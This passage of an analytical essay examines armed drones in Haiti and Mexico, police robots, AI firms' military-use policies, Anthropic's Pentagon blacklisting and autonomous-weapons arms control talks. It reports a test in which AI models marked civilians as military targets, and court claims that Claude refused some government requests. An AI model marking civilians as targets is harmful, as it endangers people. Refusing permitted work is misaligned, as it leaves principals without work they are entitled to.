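| Drones and helicopters | 419 | 171 | 32 (5%) |

On these figures, attacks from the air were much less likely than raids to hit bystanders. A pilot who can watch a target for several minutes may well make fewer mistakes than an officer firing from an armoured vehicle. But the gap also depends on who counts as a gang member. Investigators cannot easily check this in districts that gangs control, and a man who dies beside a gang leader may be recorded as a member even if he wasn't one.

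The number of bystanders hit from the air appears to have fallen since. BINUH counted nine between April and June 2026, six of them children, according to Global Issues' *Haiti ramps up the fight against gangs in the capital* (2026). Radio Télévision Caraibes' *Plus de 1 100 morts en Haïti en trois mois, selon l'ONU* reports that explosive drones killed four people and injured ten over the next three months. That count probably also covers only bystanders, because such a low total for all casualties would mean that the campaign had almost stopped.

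The strikes had slowed but not stopped. Il Post reported in December 2026 that there were fewer because gangs had left some central districts that had been frequent targets. Salvadoran soldiers had arrived in late October with their own explosive drones, and three of the soldiers had died in an accident while handling one. Jamaica Observer's *Haitian gang leader killed as security forces intensify operations* (2026) reports that in November the prime minister announced the death of Mathias Saintil, who led a gang in the Cité Soleil slum, during a series of operations that involved explosive drones.

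### How the gangs responded

Several gang leaders had also tried to acquire or use explosive drones, according to an earlier BINUH report covering April to June 2025. Human Rights Watch heard of two failed tests in May 2025, and Haitian police were investigating people suspected of smuggling drones through the Dominican Republic for the gangs. But almost a year after the government's first drone strikes, Human Rights Watch found no evidence of widespread use by gangs.

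The gangs responded mostly without drones. Some members retreated to their strongholds for fear of the strikes, and leaders killed others who tried to leave. Gangs put up barricades against the police and killed residents they suspected of informing. They also stepped up their attacks outside the capital. BINUH's local sources described some attacks near Kenscoff, in the hills south of the city, as retaliation for police operations a few days earlier.

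The government was reacting to a real threat, so the campaign does well on the first two tests for a spiral. However, the threat came from the gangs' guns and numbers, so the government would have had the same reason to buy drones even if every gang had promised not to use any. The gangs also live by extortion, which makes them greedy actors, so Schweller would see no security dilemma.

The timing of the strikes also does not fit a spiral well. BINUH reported that the gangs' expansion within the capital slowed sharply between April and June 2025, and that the gangs were largely confined to their own areas by the end of the year. Yet Human Rights Watch counted 57 drone operations between November and 21 January, nearly double the 29 of the previous three months. The government may have moved from saving itself to retaking the city, or the task force may have become better at finding targets.

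Vectus also has a commercial interest in the campaign. Prince said in August 2025 that the company had a ten-year agreement with Haiti that would include a role in collecting import taxes. The contract gives the company a reason to stay that is unrelated to the government's fear, though it doesn't show that Prince wants the gangs to survive.

The drones have probably made the government safer, at least for now. The UN's *Interim report of the Panel of Experts on Haiti* (2026) found that security operations had disrupted several gangs and slowed their expansion in the capital, but called these gains fragile without a lasting security presence. Gang members have since drifted back into Bel Air and La Saline, districts that security forces had cleared earlier in 2026. Residents have gained less than the government, and Da Rin said the drones had frightened both the gangs and the nearly three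 million people who live under them.

### Cartel drones in Mexico

Mexican criminal groups have used armed drones for longer than Haiti's government has. The most commonly cited figures for cartel drone attacks are 5 in 2020, 107 in 2021, 233 in 2022 and 260 in the first half of 2023. Kempkey and colleagues take these figures from a June 2025 article by Henry Ziemer of CSIS, and the data appear to come from Mexico's defence ministry. If there were as many attacks in the second half of 2023 as in the first, the year's total was 520, more than twice that of 2022. Some of the early growth may be due to better record-keeping, since soldiers had little reason to log drone attacks separately when they were rare.

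*Haiti among nations using drones for organised*, a CNN report by Amaya, cites a more recent count by ACLED, an organisation that tracks political violence. ACLED recorded about 670 armed-drone events in Latin America from 2018 to 21 August 2026, more than 72 per cent of them since the start of 2025. That leaves fewer than 190 for the whole region in the seven years before 2025, although the older Mexican figures add up to 605 for Mexico alone by the middle of 2023. Both counts show rapid growth, but they must use very different definitions or sources, so adding ACLED's recent events to the Mexican figures would produce a meaningless trend.

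ACLED recorded armed drones in 182 municipalities, 97 of them in Colombia, which suggests that Mexico is no longer the centre of the problem.

None of these totals separates attacks on rival cartels from attacks on soldiers. David Mora, who studies Mexico for the International Crisis Group, told CNN that most reports of drones come from the country's interior, not the border. Many are from Sinaloa, where factions of the local cartel are fighting each other. He said groups in Sinaloa and Michoacán use drones more to control territory and fight one another. He thought groups in Tamaulipas, on the American border, were more likely to use them for surveillance.

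The fighting between cartels looks most like an arms race, because both sides can buy the same commercial drones and attach explosives to them. A group under attack from the air has good reason to want drones of its own. But these groups are already fighting over territory and smuggling routes, so, as in Ukraine, neither side has to guess the other's intentions. Each would gain by bombing a rival that had no drones, which makes their situation closer to a prisoner's dilemma than to a stag hunt.

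Drones also have uses that require no armed rival. *Drones Fuel Criminal Arms Race in Latin America* (Jaramillo, 2025) lists confronting security forces, transporting illicit goods and intimidating communities. A cartel with no rivals or soldiers to fight would still want drones for the last two. Gangs in Brazil were using drones to fly contraband into prisons by 2014, years before anyone in the region was counting drone bombings.

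Foreign expertise has helped the technology spread. Mexican groups have sought out former Colombian soldiers to improve how they attach explosives to drones. Ukrainian counterintelligence has investigated reports that people linked to cartels joined Ukraine's International Legion to learn to fly drones, though Kempkey and colleagues point out that attacks began rising before those reports.

### The Mexican state's response

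Mexico's defence secretary, Ricardo Trevilla, said in 2026 that the armed forces had deployed 165 counter-drone systems along the northern border. That deployment fits American worries about smuggling better than it fits the fighting between cartels in Sinaloa and Michoacán, neither of which is on that border. The United States has agreed to let Mexico buy drones and counter-drone equipment through the US Army's digital marketplace. American forces used a laser to shoot down three drones near the Texas border that allegedly belonged to Mexican cartels.

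This is clearly a reaction to the cartels' drones. It is less clear whether the cartels have reacted in turn. Mora said that some of their drones can now carry very heavy loads and that their short range is improving, but those changes would help as much against another cartel as against soldiers. It would be better evidence if, where the army has installed jammers, the cartels switched to drones that resist jamming, such as the fibre-optic models used in Ukraine.

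In Colombia, the state and its armed enemies come closer to arming in response to each other. Guerrillas there have fitted drones with thermal cameras and launched several at once in coordinated attacks. The new president, Abelardo de la Espriella, has arranged to borrow three American MQ-9A Reapers, large remotely piloted aircraft that could watch drug-trafficking routes and carry out strikes. But the government has fought these groups and their predecessors for decades, and would probably want the Reapers even if its opponents had only rifles.

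### Police robots in the United States

On 7 July 2016 a gunman killed five police officers in Dallas and then held out in a college building. When negotiations failed, the police fixed about a pound of plastic explosive to the arm of a bomb-disposal robot, drove it close to him and set off the charge, killing him. This was the first known time American police had killed someone with a robot. The police chief, David Brown, said any other option would have put officers in grave danger. A grand jury declined to charge those involved.

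The Dallas police had bought the robot years earlier to deal with bombs, and they used it as they did that night because of the gunman. A robot could also have given the officers more time, as it might for the policeman in Jervis's dark alley, but they decided against waiting, partly because the gunman claimed to have planted bombs in the city.

In 2022, San Francisco police proposed a standing rule that would let them use robots to kill if lives were in imminent danger and no other use of force would do. A new California law required local elected bodies to approve police rules on military equipment. The police had 17 robots, none of them armed, and said they might attach explosives to reach violent or armed suspects. The Board of Supervisors approved the rule by 8 votes to 3 on 29 November. After a week of protests, it voted to ban the use of deadly force by robots temporarily and sent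 the question back to a committee. Police in nearby Oakland had already dropped the idea of a robot that could fire shotgun rounds.

In June 2022, the Taser manufacturer Axon announced plans for a remotely operated drone that could stun an attacker. Nine days earlier, a gunman had killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, wanted the drone to stop a gunman in less than 60 seconds. The company's ethics advisory board had recently voted 8–4 against even a limited trial with police. Axon halted the project within days, but nine of the board's 12 members resigned anyway.

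In 2025, however, Florida's legislature funded a trial of drones in schools. Pilots at another private company fly the drones remotely and can use them to pepper-spray an attacker. The Axon case therefore shows that a company's advisers can delay a product, but not that they can keep it off the market.

### What police say they need

Police departments have mostly used drones and robots for observation rather than as weapons. In 2018 the police in Chula Vista, California, began sending camera drones to emergency calls from fixed launch sites, and many American departments have copied them. The main argument for these drones is speed, because they fly over traffic and often arrive before a patrol car. They also save staff time when the video shows that no officer needs to go.

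In 2023 New York City leased a K5, an unarmed patrol robot, for a subway station at about $9 an hour. Mayor Eric Adams said this was below the minimum wage. Officers had to accompany the robot, so it saved little labour, and the city retired it within months.

Speed and staffing would remain reasons even if every suspect were unarmed, so they fail the third test. Police do cite an armed adversary when they ask for permission to kill, as in Dallas and San Francisco. But a lone gunman does not build up arms over time as a rival would. He will usually be dead or in custody long before he could respond to what the police have bought, and the next gunman will know little more than he did. Police and suspects may still fear each other in a dangerous encounter, as Jervis thought, without starting an arms race.

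Crowds can respond to police drones, though generally not with drones of their own. In February 2024, police in the Indian state of Haryana used drones to drop tear gas on farmers marching towards Delhi, and some farmers flew kites to try to bring the drones down. The police used drones to stop the march by reaching people well behind the front of the crowd, not to counter any threat of armed drones from the farmers.

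Armed police drones were still rare in early 2026. Human Rights Watch knew of no place other than Haiti where law enforcement had repeatedly used quadcopters with explosives. The technology is cheap and widely available, and police in many countries face heavily armed criminals, so the law is a likely reason that so few police forces use it. International human rights standards allow police to kill deliberately only when this is strictly unavoidable to protect life, and a planned strike on a gang member will seldom meet that condition.

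Such rules need someone to enforce them. In San Francisco, elected officials had to vote in public, and angry residents changed the result within a week. Haiti's parliament has not functioned since 2019, and the government has repeatedly put off elections. Taipei Times (2026) reports that the task force has operated outside the oversight of the national police. The UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, told the Human Rights Council that most of the strikes were probably unlawful, according to New York Carib News. But by the end of 2025, BINUH had no information that the authorities had opened any investigation into deaths or injuries from the operations. The American government also had some influence, because Vectus needed a State Department licence to export its services, and the department granted one.

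San Francisco gave up lethal robots without asking for anything in return. It could do so because its police kept their guns and would be no more exposed than before. A state that feared a rival's robots could hardly do the same, since it would be accepting the worst outcome in the stag hunt.

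## How AI companies explain their military work

Several AI companies once limited military uses of their products without asking competitors to do the same, much as San Francisco gave up lethal police robots. OpenAI, Meta and Google each loosened their limits between January 2024 and February 2025. In 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to drop two of its limits on military use, and the Pentagon blacklisted it.

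A company might drop such a limit because its leaders fear that a foreign state will overtake their country, that a competitor will take the contract, or that their own government will punish them for refusing. Only fear of a foreign state involves a security dilemma in the strict sense, because a company that loses a contract loses money rather than safety. But competition for contracts can trap companies in a similar way.

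Suppose two companies compete for military work worth 100. Each would count unlimited military use of its models as a loss of 40, because staff would resign or because its leaders think it wrong. If both companies limit military use, or neither does, they share the work equally. If only one limits it, the other gets all the work.

| | B keeps its limits | B drops them |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps its limits | 50, 50 | 0, 60 |
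| A drops them | 60, 0 | 10, 10 |

Each company does better by dropping its limits, whatever the other does, so both drop them and end up with 10 instead of the 50 they would get by keeping them. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it can arise without a foreign enemy.

A government threat can make a company drop its limits even when it has no competitors. Such a company would normally keep its limits, since it earns 100 with them and 60 without them. If the government threatened a penalty of 45 for keeping them, the company would earn only 55 and would give in. The third test for a spiral can therefore separate the pressures. If China gave up military AI, American companies would have less to fear from China, but they would still want the contracts and face the threats.

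### How OpenAI, Meta and Google changed their rules

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned "weapons development" and "military and warfare", as The Intercept (2024) reported. The new policy still banned using OpenAI's services to develop weapons or harm people, but no longer mentioned the military. According to The Decoder, a spokesperson said the company wanted universal principles that were easy to remember and apply. OpenAI also told Verdict that it was already working on cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and that the old wording was unclear about whether such work was allowed.

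Neither explanation mentioned a foreign rival. In *ChatGPT Coming To an Army Near You*, Palazzolo wrote that the narrower ban could let OpenAI into the lucrative market for defence technology. By October 2024, OpenAI (2024) was arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that AI could help them deter adversaries. Its leaders may have believed this all along, but the company first gave this reason nine months after the decision, so it is weak evidence of why they made it.

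Meta cited foreign competition when it opened its Llama models to American defence agencies and contractors in November 2024. In *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*, Clegg (2024), then Meta's president of global affairs, wrote that China and other competitors were investing heavily to leap ahead of the United States. He also said one contractor was adapting Llama to help plan operations and find adversaries' vulnerabilities. Gizmodo noted that the move departed from Meta's acceptable use policy. The move also followed news that the Chinese military was using Llama.

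Clegg also expected the world to settle on one open-source standard for AI and wanted it to be American. Fortune (2024) read his post mainly as an attempt to present Meta's kind of open-source AI as the right one. The wish to set a standard is compatible with fear of China, which could explain why Meta let the American military use a model that China's military already had. But that fear does not explain why Meta gave its models away to everyone, including China. The wish to set a standard explains that much better.

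Google promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons, after employees protested against its work on a Pentagon project to analyse drone video. It dropped the promise in February 2025. Google's *Responsible AI* announced the new principles without mentioning the old pledge. It cited a "global competition" for leadership in AI and said democracies should lead. It also pointed out that AI was now widely used and that governments and standards bodies had frameworks for it.

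Xi Jinping had called for faster progress towards "intelligentised" warfare in 2017, the year before Google made its promise, so China's military ambitions cannot fully explain why Google dropped it. Google's leaders may have become more worried about China since then. But by 2025 OpenAI and Meta had also loosened their rules, so keeping the promise could have lost Google more business than before.

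### Anthropic's two exceptions

Anthropic worked willingly with the military. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), said the company was the first leading AI developer to put its models on the government's classified networks, where the military used them for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. He wrote of the need to defeat "our autocratic adversaries" and said Anthropic had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. If the figure is right, giving up that revenue is better evidence of fear of China than anything OpenAI, Meta or Google wrote.

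In September 2025 the Pentagon insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses", according to a court petition described in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons, which Amodei defined as weapons that select and engage targets with no human in the loop.

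Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell denied that the department had any interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, Common Dreams reported. If so, the exceptions would not have prevented anything the Pentagon wanted to do. But officials objected to letting a supplier restrict lawful operations, and Parnell warned that this could endanger troops, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Officials may also have wanted to keep full autonomy as an option, since the Pentagon acknowledged in its April 2026 targeting doctrine that rivals might force it to adopt it.

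The talks broke down over wording. Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that legal language in the Pentagon's last offer would let the Pentagon disregard the safeguards at will. The Pentagon set a deadline of 5:01 p.m. on 27 February. It threatened to blacklist Anthropic and to use the Defense Production Act, which gives the government powers over private industry, to force the company to remove the safeguards.

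Amodei called these threats contradictory, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential. Claude could be both, because an army that depends on a tool has more to lose if it won't work. However, Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the Pentagon kept using Claude in the war with Iran after the talks collapsed, which is hard to reconcile with Claude being an urgent danger.

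Shortly before the deadline, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. After it passed, Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label normally reserved for firms tied to foreign adversaries. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* said the company would challenge the designation in court and that no punishment would change its position.

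### OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon

OpenAI announced its own deal for classified networks the same night. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI strikes deal with Pentagon following Claude blacklisting* described the deal as having the same two conditions. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later admitted that it "looked opportunistic and sloppy", according to a timeline by Failure First (2026) that credits CNBC.

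The timing shows how quickly a competitor can replace a company that refuses, but not that OpenAI wanted to harm Anthropic. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says the company opposed the supply chain label and asked the Pentagon to offer every AI developer the same terms. OpenAI said it made the deal because potential adversaries were increasingly using AI and because it wanted to calm the dispute between the Pentagon and AI companies.

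The published contract allows "all lawful purposes". It forbids using OpenAI's models to independently direct autonomous weapons wherever "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each shot, so this clause alone would leave a large gap. OpenAI also relies on running its models only in data centres, with its own safety software and security-cleared staff. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board. That is true of a drone that flies without a radio link, like the later V2U. A drone with a working link could in principle get its targets from a distant data centre, so the protection also depends on OpenAI noticing and stopping such use.

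OpenAI said in principles published in July 2026 that work on targeting was "not categorically disallowed". It requires "appropriate human judgment" over the use of force, but people need not approve every action if they decide what kinds of target a system may attack, where and for how long. An autonomous weapon that hunts for trucks within a set area might meet this condition. However, Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts do not allow its technology to direct autonomous weapons. How much this rules out depends on what the company means by "autonomous".

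The Pentagon could also turn to other developers. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes close military ties at OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic, based on records obtained through a lawsuit. *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026) reports that 90 per cent of the Pentagon's classified AI workload had moved away from Anthropic by September 2026.

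### Two court rulings

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two laws. In August 2026 Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, struck down the designation under one of them, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" might compromise a national security system. She found that the designation violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech because the government had wanted to make a public example of the company.

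The other law covers interference by "any person". In September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under this law. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the majority thought a supplier could be a risk without hostile intent. The judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). But they thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the military considered necessary.

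That fear had some basis. The court record describes Claude refusing some government requests involving threat assessments and classified documents, according to PJ Media's *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026). Anthropic had said that, to its knowledge, its two exceptions had not affected a single government mission. Both claims can be true, because Claude may have refused those requests for reasons unrelated to the two exceptions. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the majority had read the word "manipulate" in the law too broadly.

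In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November. The court had still not decided by 20 November, though Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely. That day Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk. He complained that its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, a much broader objection than one to the two exceptions alone.

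The courts disagreed about the Pentagon's motive. Lin saw punishment for speech, while the appeals court's majority saw a response to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term. Any customer may stop buying a product whose terms it dislikes, but the Pentagon also barred contractors from using Claude in their work for it and threatened to force Anthropic to remove the safeguards. Whatever the motive, other companies could see the consequences of refusing.

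Anthropic estimates that it has lost billions of dollars in business, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. It still raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the stock market in November 2026, Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports. A company with many civilian customers can survive being branded a security risk, but one that sells mainly to the military might not.

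### Whether to take part

OpenAI's July principles make a strong case for taking part in military work. Elected governments, not a few private companies, should decide how a country defends itself, and they need access to powerful AI for defense and to learn how to regulate it. If democracies go without it, their adversaries may still use AI, with fewer constraints. A company that takes part can also build in safeguards and tell officials when a model is not ready, instead of leaving those decisions to another supplier.

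Amodei accepts much of this. He agrees that the military should make military decisions, and thinks even fully autonomous weapons may prove critical to national defence. The weakest argument is the one about what another supplier would do. Every supplier can make it, and if they all act on it, they will all drop limits they would have preferred to keep. Chinese companies can also use the argument about adversaries to justify helping their own armed forces.

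The best argument for refusing is that today's models are too unreliable to choose whom to attack. If Amodei is right, the United States loses little security from Anthropic's refusal, because an army gains nothing by being first with a weapon that attacks the wrong people. The developer may also know its model's faults better than the buyer does. Amodei also argued that "lawful" is too weak a limit on surveillance. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

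A test by the evaluation firm Vals AI supports the argument about reliability. NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing* reports that, in the test, models from several companies marked military targets in battlefield images when asked, and some also marked civilians. Anthropic's models were among the most willing, although the company's rules had barred building targeting software since October 2026. This suggests that a written rule doesn't guarantee a model will refuse. Anthropic called the results "not acceptable".

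Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons may also be temporary. It offered to help the Pentagon make the technology more reliable, and if that work succeeded, its main reason for refusing would disappear. Until then, its refusal protects people only if other developers also refuse or keep effective limits.

### One rule for every company

Unlike states, companies have a government above them that could impose the same limit on all of them. OpenAI says it supports legislation on the riskiest military uses of AI, and Amodei has called for regulation of all leading American developers. Companies in the prisoner's dilemma above would want such a law, because it would let each earn 50 instead of 10. But this support is only modest evidence that AI companies feel trapped, since it is easy to endorse a law in general terms and large companies can often afford regulation more easily than small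 ones.

The government that would regulate these companies is also their customer, and its defence department wants no limits beyond existing law. Congress could overrule the department with a law, which could stop American companies from competing to drop their limits. But the law would not bind developers in China, so the fear of falling behind a foreign state would remain.

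## What arms control talks reveal about motives

An agreement between governments would bind the rival too, so it could ease the fear of falling behind, which a law on a country's own companies cannot do. Under the fifth test, an actor that builds only out of fear should accept a limit if it can check that its rival complies. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, and several with the most advanced armed forces have resisted binding rules. Their resistance may suggest that they want more than safety, but a frightened government can also have good reasons to refuse.

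### Why a frightened government may refuse

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that governments seldom agree to arms control because inspectors would learn too much. Inspectors who visit a base to look for banned weapons also learn how to attack it. Fear of cheating cannot be the whole explanation, they argue, because with strict enough inspections each government could prove that it is complying, and neither would need to trust the other.

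In their formal model, state B can arm in secret, and state A rewards B for not doing so. If B values future payoffs almost as much as present ones, B complies without inspections when

[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *λG* − *k*

Here *λ* is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, and *τ* is the chance that A's spies and satellites detect one that has not yet succeeded. *S* is the most that A can offer B for complying, *G* is how much better off B would be with the weapon than if A had caught it cheating, and *k* is the cost of trying.

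Suppose *S* is 20, *G* is 100, *λ* is 10 per cent and *k* is 1. Cheating then gains B an average of 9. If A has a 50 per cent chance of detecting the programme, B can expect to lose 11 of its reward by cheating, so it complies. If A has only a 10 per cent chance, B can expect to lose 3.8, so it cheats. With these numbers, the deal works only if A's chance of detecting the programme is at least 39 per cent.

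The model also assumes that everyone finds out as soon as B has the weapon. This is reasonable for a battleship, but a state could let its drones choose their own targets without anyone noticing. B's expected loss at the lower detection rate would be only about 2.

Inspections could raise the detection rate. But if they also showed A how to destroy B's air defences, A might gain more by attacking than by keeping the deal. B would then have reason to keep inspectors out even if it had no intention of arming.

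After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections although it had nothing to hide. Coe and Vaynman think it did so because it believed the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never convinced other governments that Iraq had ended its weapons programmes, and their doubts contributed to the 2003 war. Anyone who took Iraq's obstruction as proof that it was still arming would have been wrong.

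Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses. France insisted on them because it could not otherwise be sure that Germany was still weaker. The most successful agreement of the period limited large warships, which spies could count without inspections. Most Cold War agreements also covered only weapons that each side could monitor by itself.

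A government's refusal to accept an arms limit is stronger evidence of greed when the required inspections are less intrusive. Suppose that 90 per cent of greedy governments would refuse a proposed limit, and that a particular government is equally likely to be greedy or to seek only security. If the inspections are so intrusive that 60 per cent of security seekers would also refuse, a refusal raises the chance that the government is greedy from 50 to 60 per cent. If the inspections are harmless and only 10 per cent of security seekers would refuse, a refusal raises that chance to 90 per cent.

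### Drones and the "dead zone"

How much inspectors need to see, and how much else they would learn, depends on the technology. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Volpe compared 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves. They looked at how easily outsiders can tell military uses from civilian ones, which they call "distinguishability" (Jervis uses the term differently), and at how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use each technology.

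| | Narrow range of uses | Used widely |
|---|---|---|
| Military use is easy to tell from civilian use | Long-range missiles: few obstacles to a deal | Warships and aircraft: deals possible with limited inspections |
| Military use is hard to tell from civilian use | Nuclear technology: deals possible with intensive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons and space weapons: the "dead zone" |

Nuclear inspectors have to look closely, but they learn little about the rest of a country's armed forces. Vaynman and Volpe found almost no arms control agreements in the "dead zone," where inspectors would have to look just as closely and would learn a great deal about those forces. Their theory concerns only the effect of technology, so politics could still make a deal on drones easier or harder.

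A limit on autonomy would be even harder to check than a limit on drones, because a state could break it by changing software. *Stepping back from the brink* (Sauer, 2021) contrasts this with the treaty on conventional forces in Europe, which relied on defining and counting hardware. Inspectors could learn more by reading the software, but they might also learn what the drone recognises as a target and how to fool it.

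Refusing such inspections is therefore weak evidence of greed. Refusal would be stronger evidence in the case of superintelligence, if Katzke and Futerman are right that a project to build it would look very different from civilian AI and be separate from the rest of the economy. A government could then open the project to inspectors without exposing much else.

### The talks of 2026

The main forum for these talks is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty restricting weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

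A group of government experts worked from 2024 to 2026 on what rules for autonomous weapons might contain. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) gives 4 September 2026 as the date the group adopted its report, while *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (Human Rights Watch, 2026) gives the early hours of the next day. The report describes what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon, affirms that complying with international law requires human control and judgement, and includes restrictions on weapons that cannot comply.

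Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on cuts. The final version no longer refers to design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. It covers only international humanitarian law, the law that governs the conduct of war. RBC-Ukraine, a Ukrainian news agency, reported that the two countries also removed a requirement that a person check AI-identified targets before a strike.

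Some of these cuts affect the risk of an arms spiral. Rules that ignore design and development would restrict how armed forces use autonomous weapons but not how many they build, so neighbours would still have reason to be afraid. Inspectors checking for human control would also need traceability, the ability to reconstruct how a weapon came to attack a target.

In October, the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. Hürriyet Daily News reports that 163 states voted for it and five against: the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea. The UN has 193 members, so the other 25 abstained or did not vote.

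The CCW's parties then met in Geneva on 16 November for the review conference they hold every five years. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, during a dispute over observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). A majority supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. Human Rights Watch (2026) and two other campaign groups had called for a one-year deadline, which about a dozen states supported.

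Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the wording became weaker.

| When | Proposed task |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mostly to specify and codify existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 a.m. | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
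| Saturday, by 3:30 a.m. | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Løvold supports a treaty and relies partly on what delegates said privately. But the conference's president, Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, also said that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

The experts will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028, and are due to recommend its legal form in 2028. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, pointed out to reporters that it could still become a binding protocol, but Anews notes that the decision does not guarantee this.

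### What the governments argued

In a 2019 working paper that Sauer quotes, Russia told the CCW that states could deal with concerns about autonomous weapons "through faithful implementation of the existing international legal norms". It took this position three years before its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, so the war cannot be the only reason for it. At the 2026 conference, the head of the Russian delegation reportedly had no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations.

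The United States also argues that existing humanitarian law provides a framework, and would rather have something like guidelines than a treaty. *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) cites a senior diplomat who said this position had hardened over the previous six months. According to RBC-Ukraine, diplomats told *The Guardian* that Russia deliberately dragged out the November talks while the American delegation looked for a statement everyone could accept.

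India shares the American preference, according to Le Poidevin, although it did not vote against the October resolution. Sauer wrote in 2021 that India saw autonomy as a chance to close the gap with more advanced armed forces. Closing that gap could serve India's security or its status.

China and Ukraine were among the states that supported, or were willing to support, a new protocol, according to RBC-Ukraine. China may give up little by supporting one. In 2018 it gave the CCW a definition of lethal autonomous weapons that covered only weapons that nobody could stop once started and that could also learn in unexpected ways. Few armies would want such a weapon, so a ban on it would leave most autonomous weapons legal.

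None of these governments faced the kind of offer the fifth test requires. The drafts Løvold describes dealt with the legal form of the rules and included no way to check compliance. A security seeker might reasonably reject a limit without such a check.

Refusing even to negotiate is better evidence of a state's motives. Because the CCW works by consensus, Russia could have joined negotiations and later blocked any inspections it considered dangerous. Its objection to the word "negotiate" suggests that it either did not want limits at all or feared the pressure that formal negotiations would create. But Russia is also at war and uses these weapons, so it has an immediate military reason to refuse, whatever it would do in peacetime.

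The argument that existing law is sufficient also has little to do with fear of a rival. A government that mainly feared cheating would have reason to ask for better checks, yet the United States and Russia helped remove traceability from the text. They may have feared that records would expose how their weapons work, but they did not publicly give that as their reason for opposing a treaty.

Support for a treaty is also weak evidence of a state's motives. China and Ukraine could support binding rules without expecting to obey them soon, because Russia was likely to block them. The General Assembly could start negotiations without consensus, which would make it harder for either state to rely on Russia's veto. Even then, Ukraine might refuse, out of fear alone, to join a treaty that didn't include Russia.

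Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also preferred a non-binding agreement, according to RBC-Ukraine. Japan and South Korea have nuclear-armed neighbours, so their position may reflect fear as much as a wish to keep a useful weapon.

### Rules on human control

Most of the proposed treaties would set rules for what people must do rather than limit the number of weapons. Sauer favours a general duty to keep meaningful human control over the use of force, with details that depend on the situation. A ship's gun that automatically fires at incoming missiles for short periods in open sea could meet this standard because of how people designed it and when they switched it on. An AI-assisted tank gun in a city would need a person to approve every shell.

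The heads of the UN and the Red Cross want to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects their operators cannot predict, as the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. warns of ‘moral red line’ on killer robots* (2026) reports. A ban on targeting people would let states keep machines that shoot down missiles and drones, so a state that wanted only to defend itself would give up less than under a ban on all autonomous weapons. Refusing the narrower ban would therefore be better evidence of greed.

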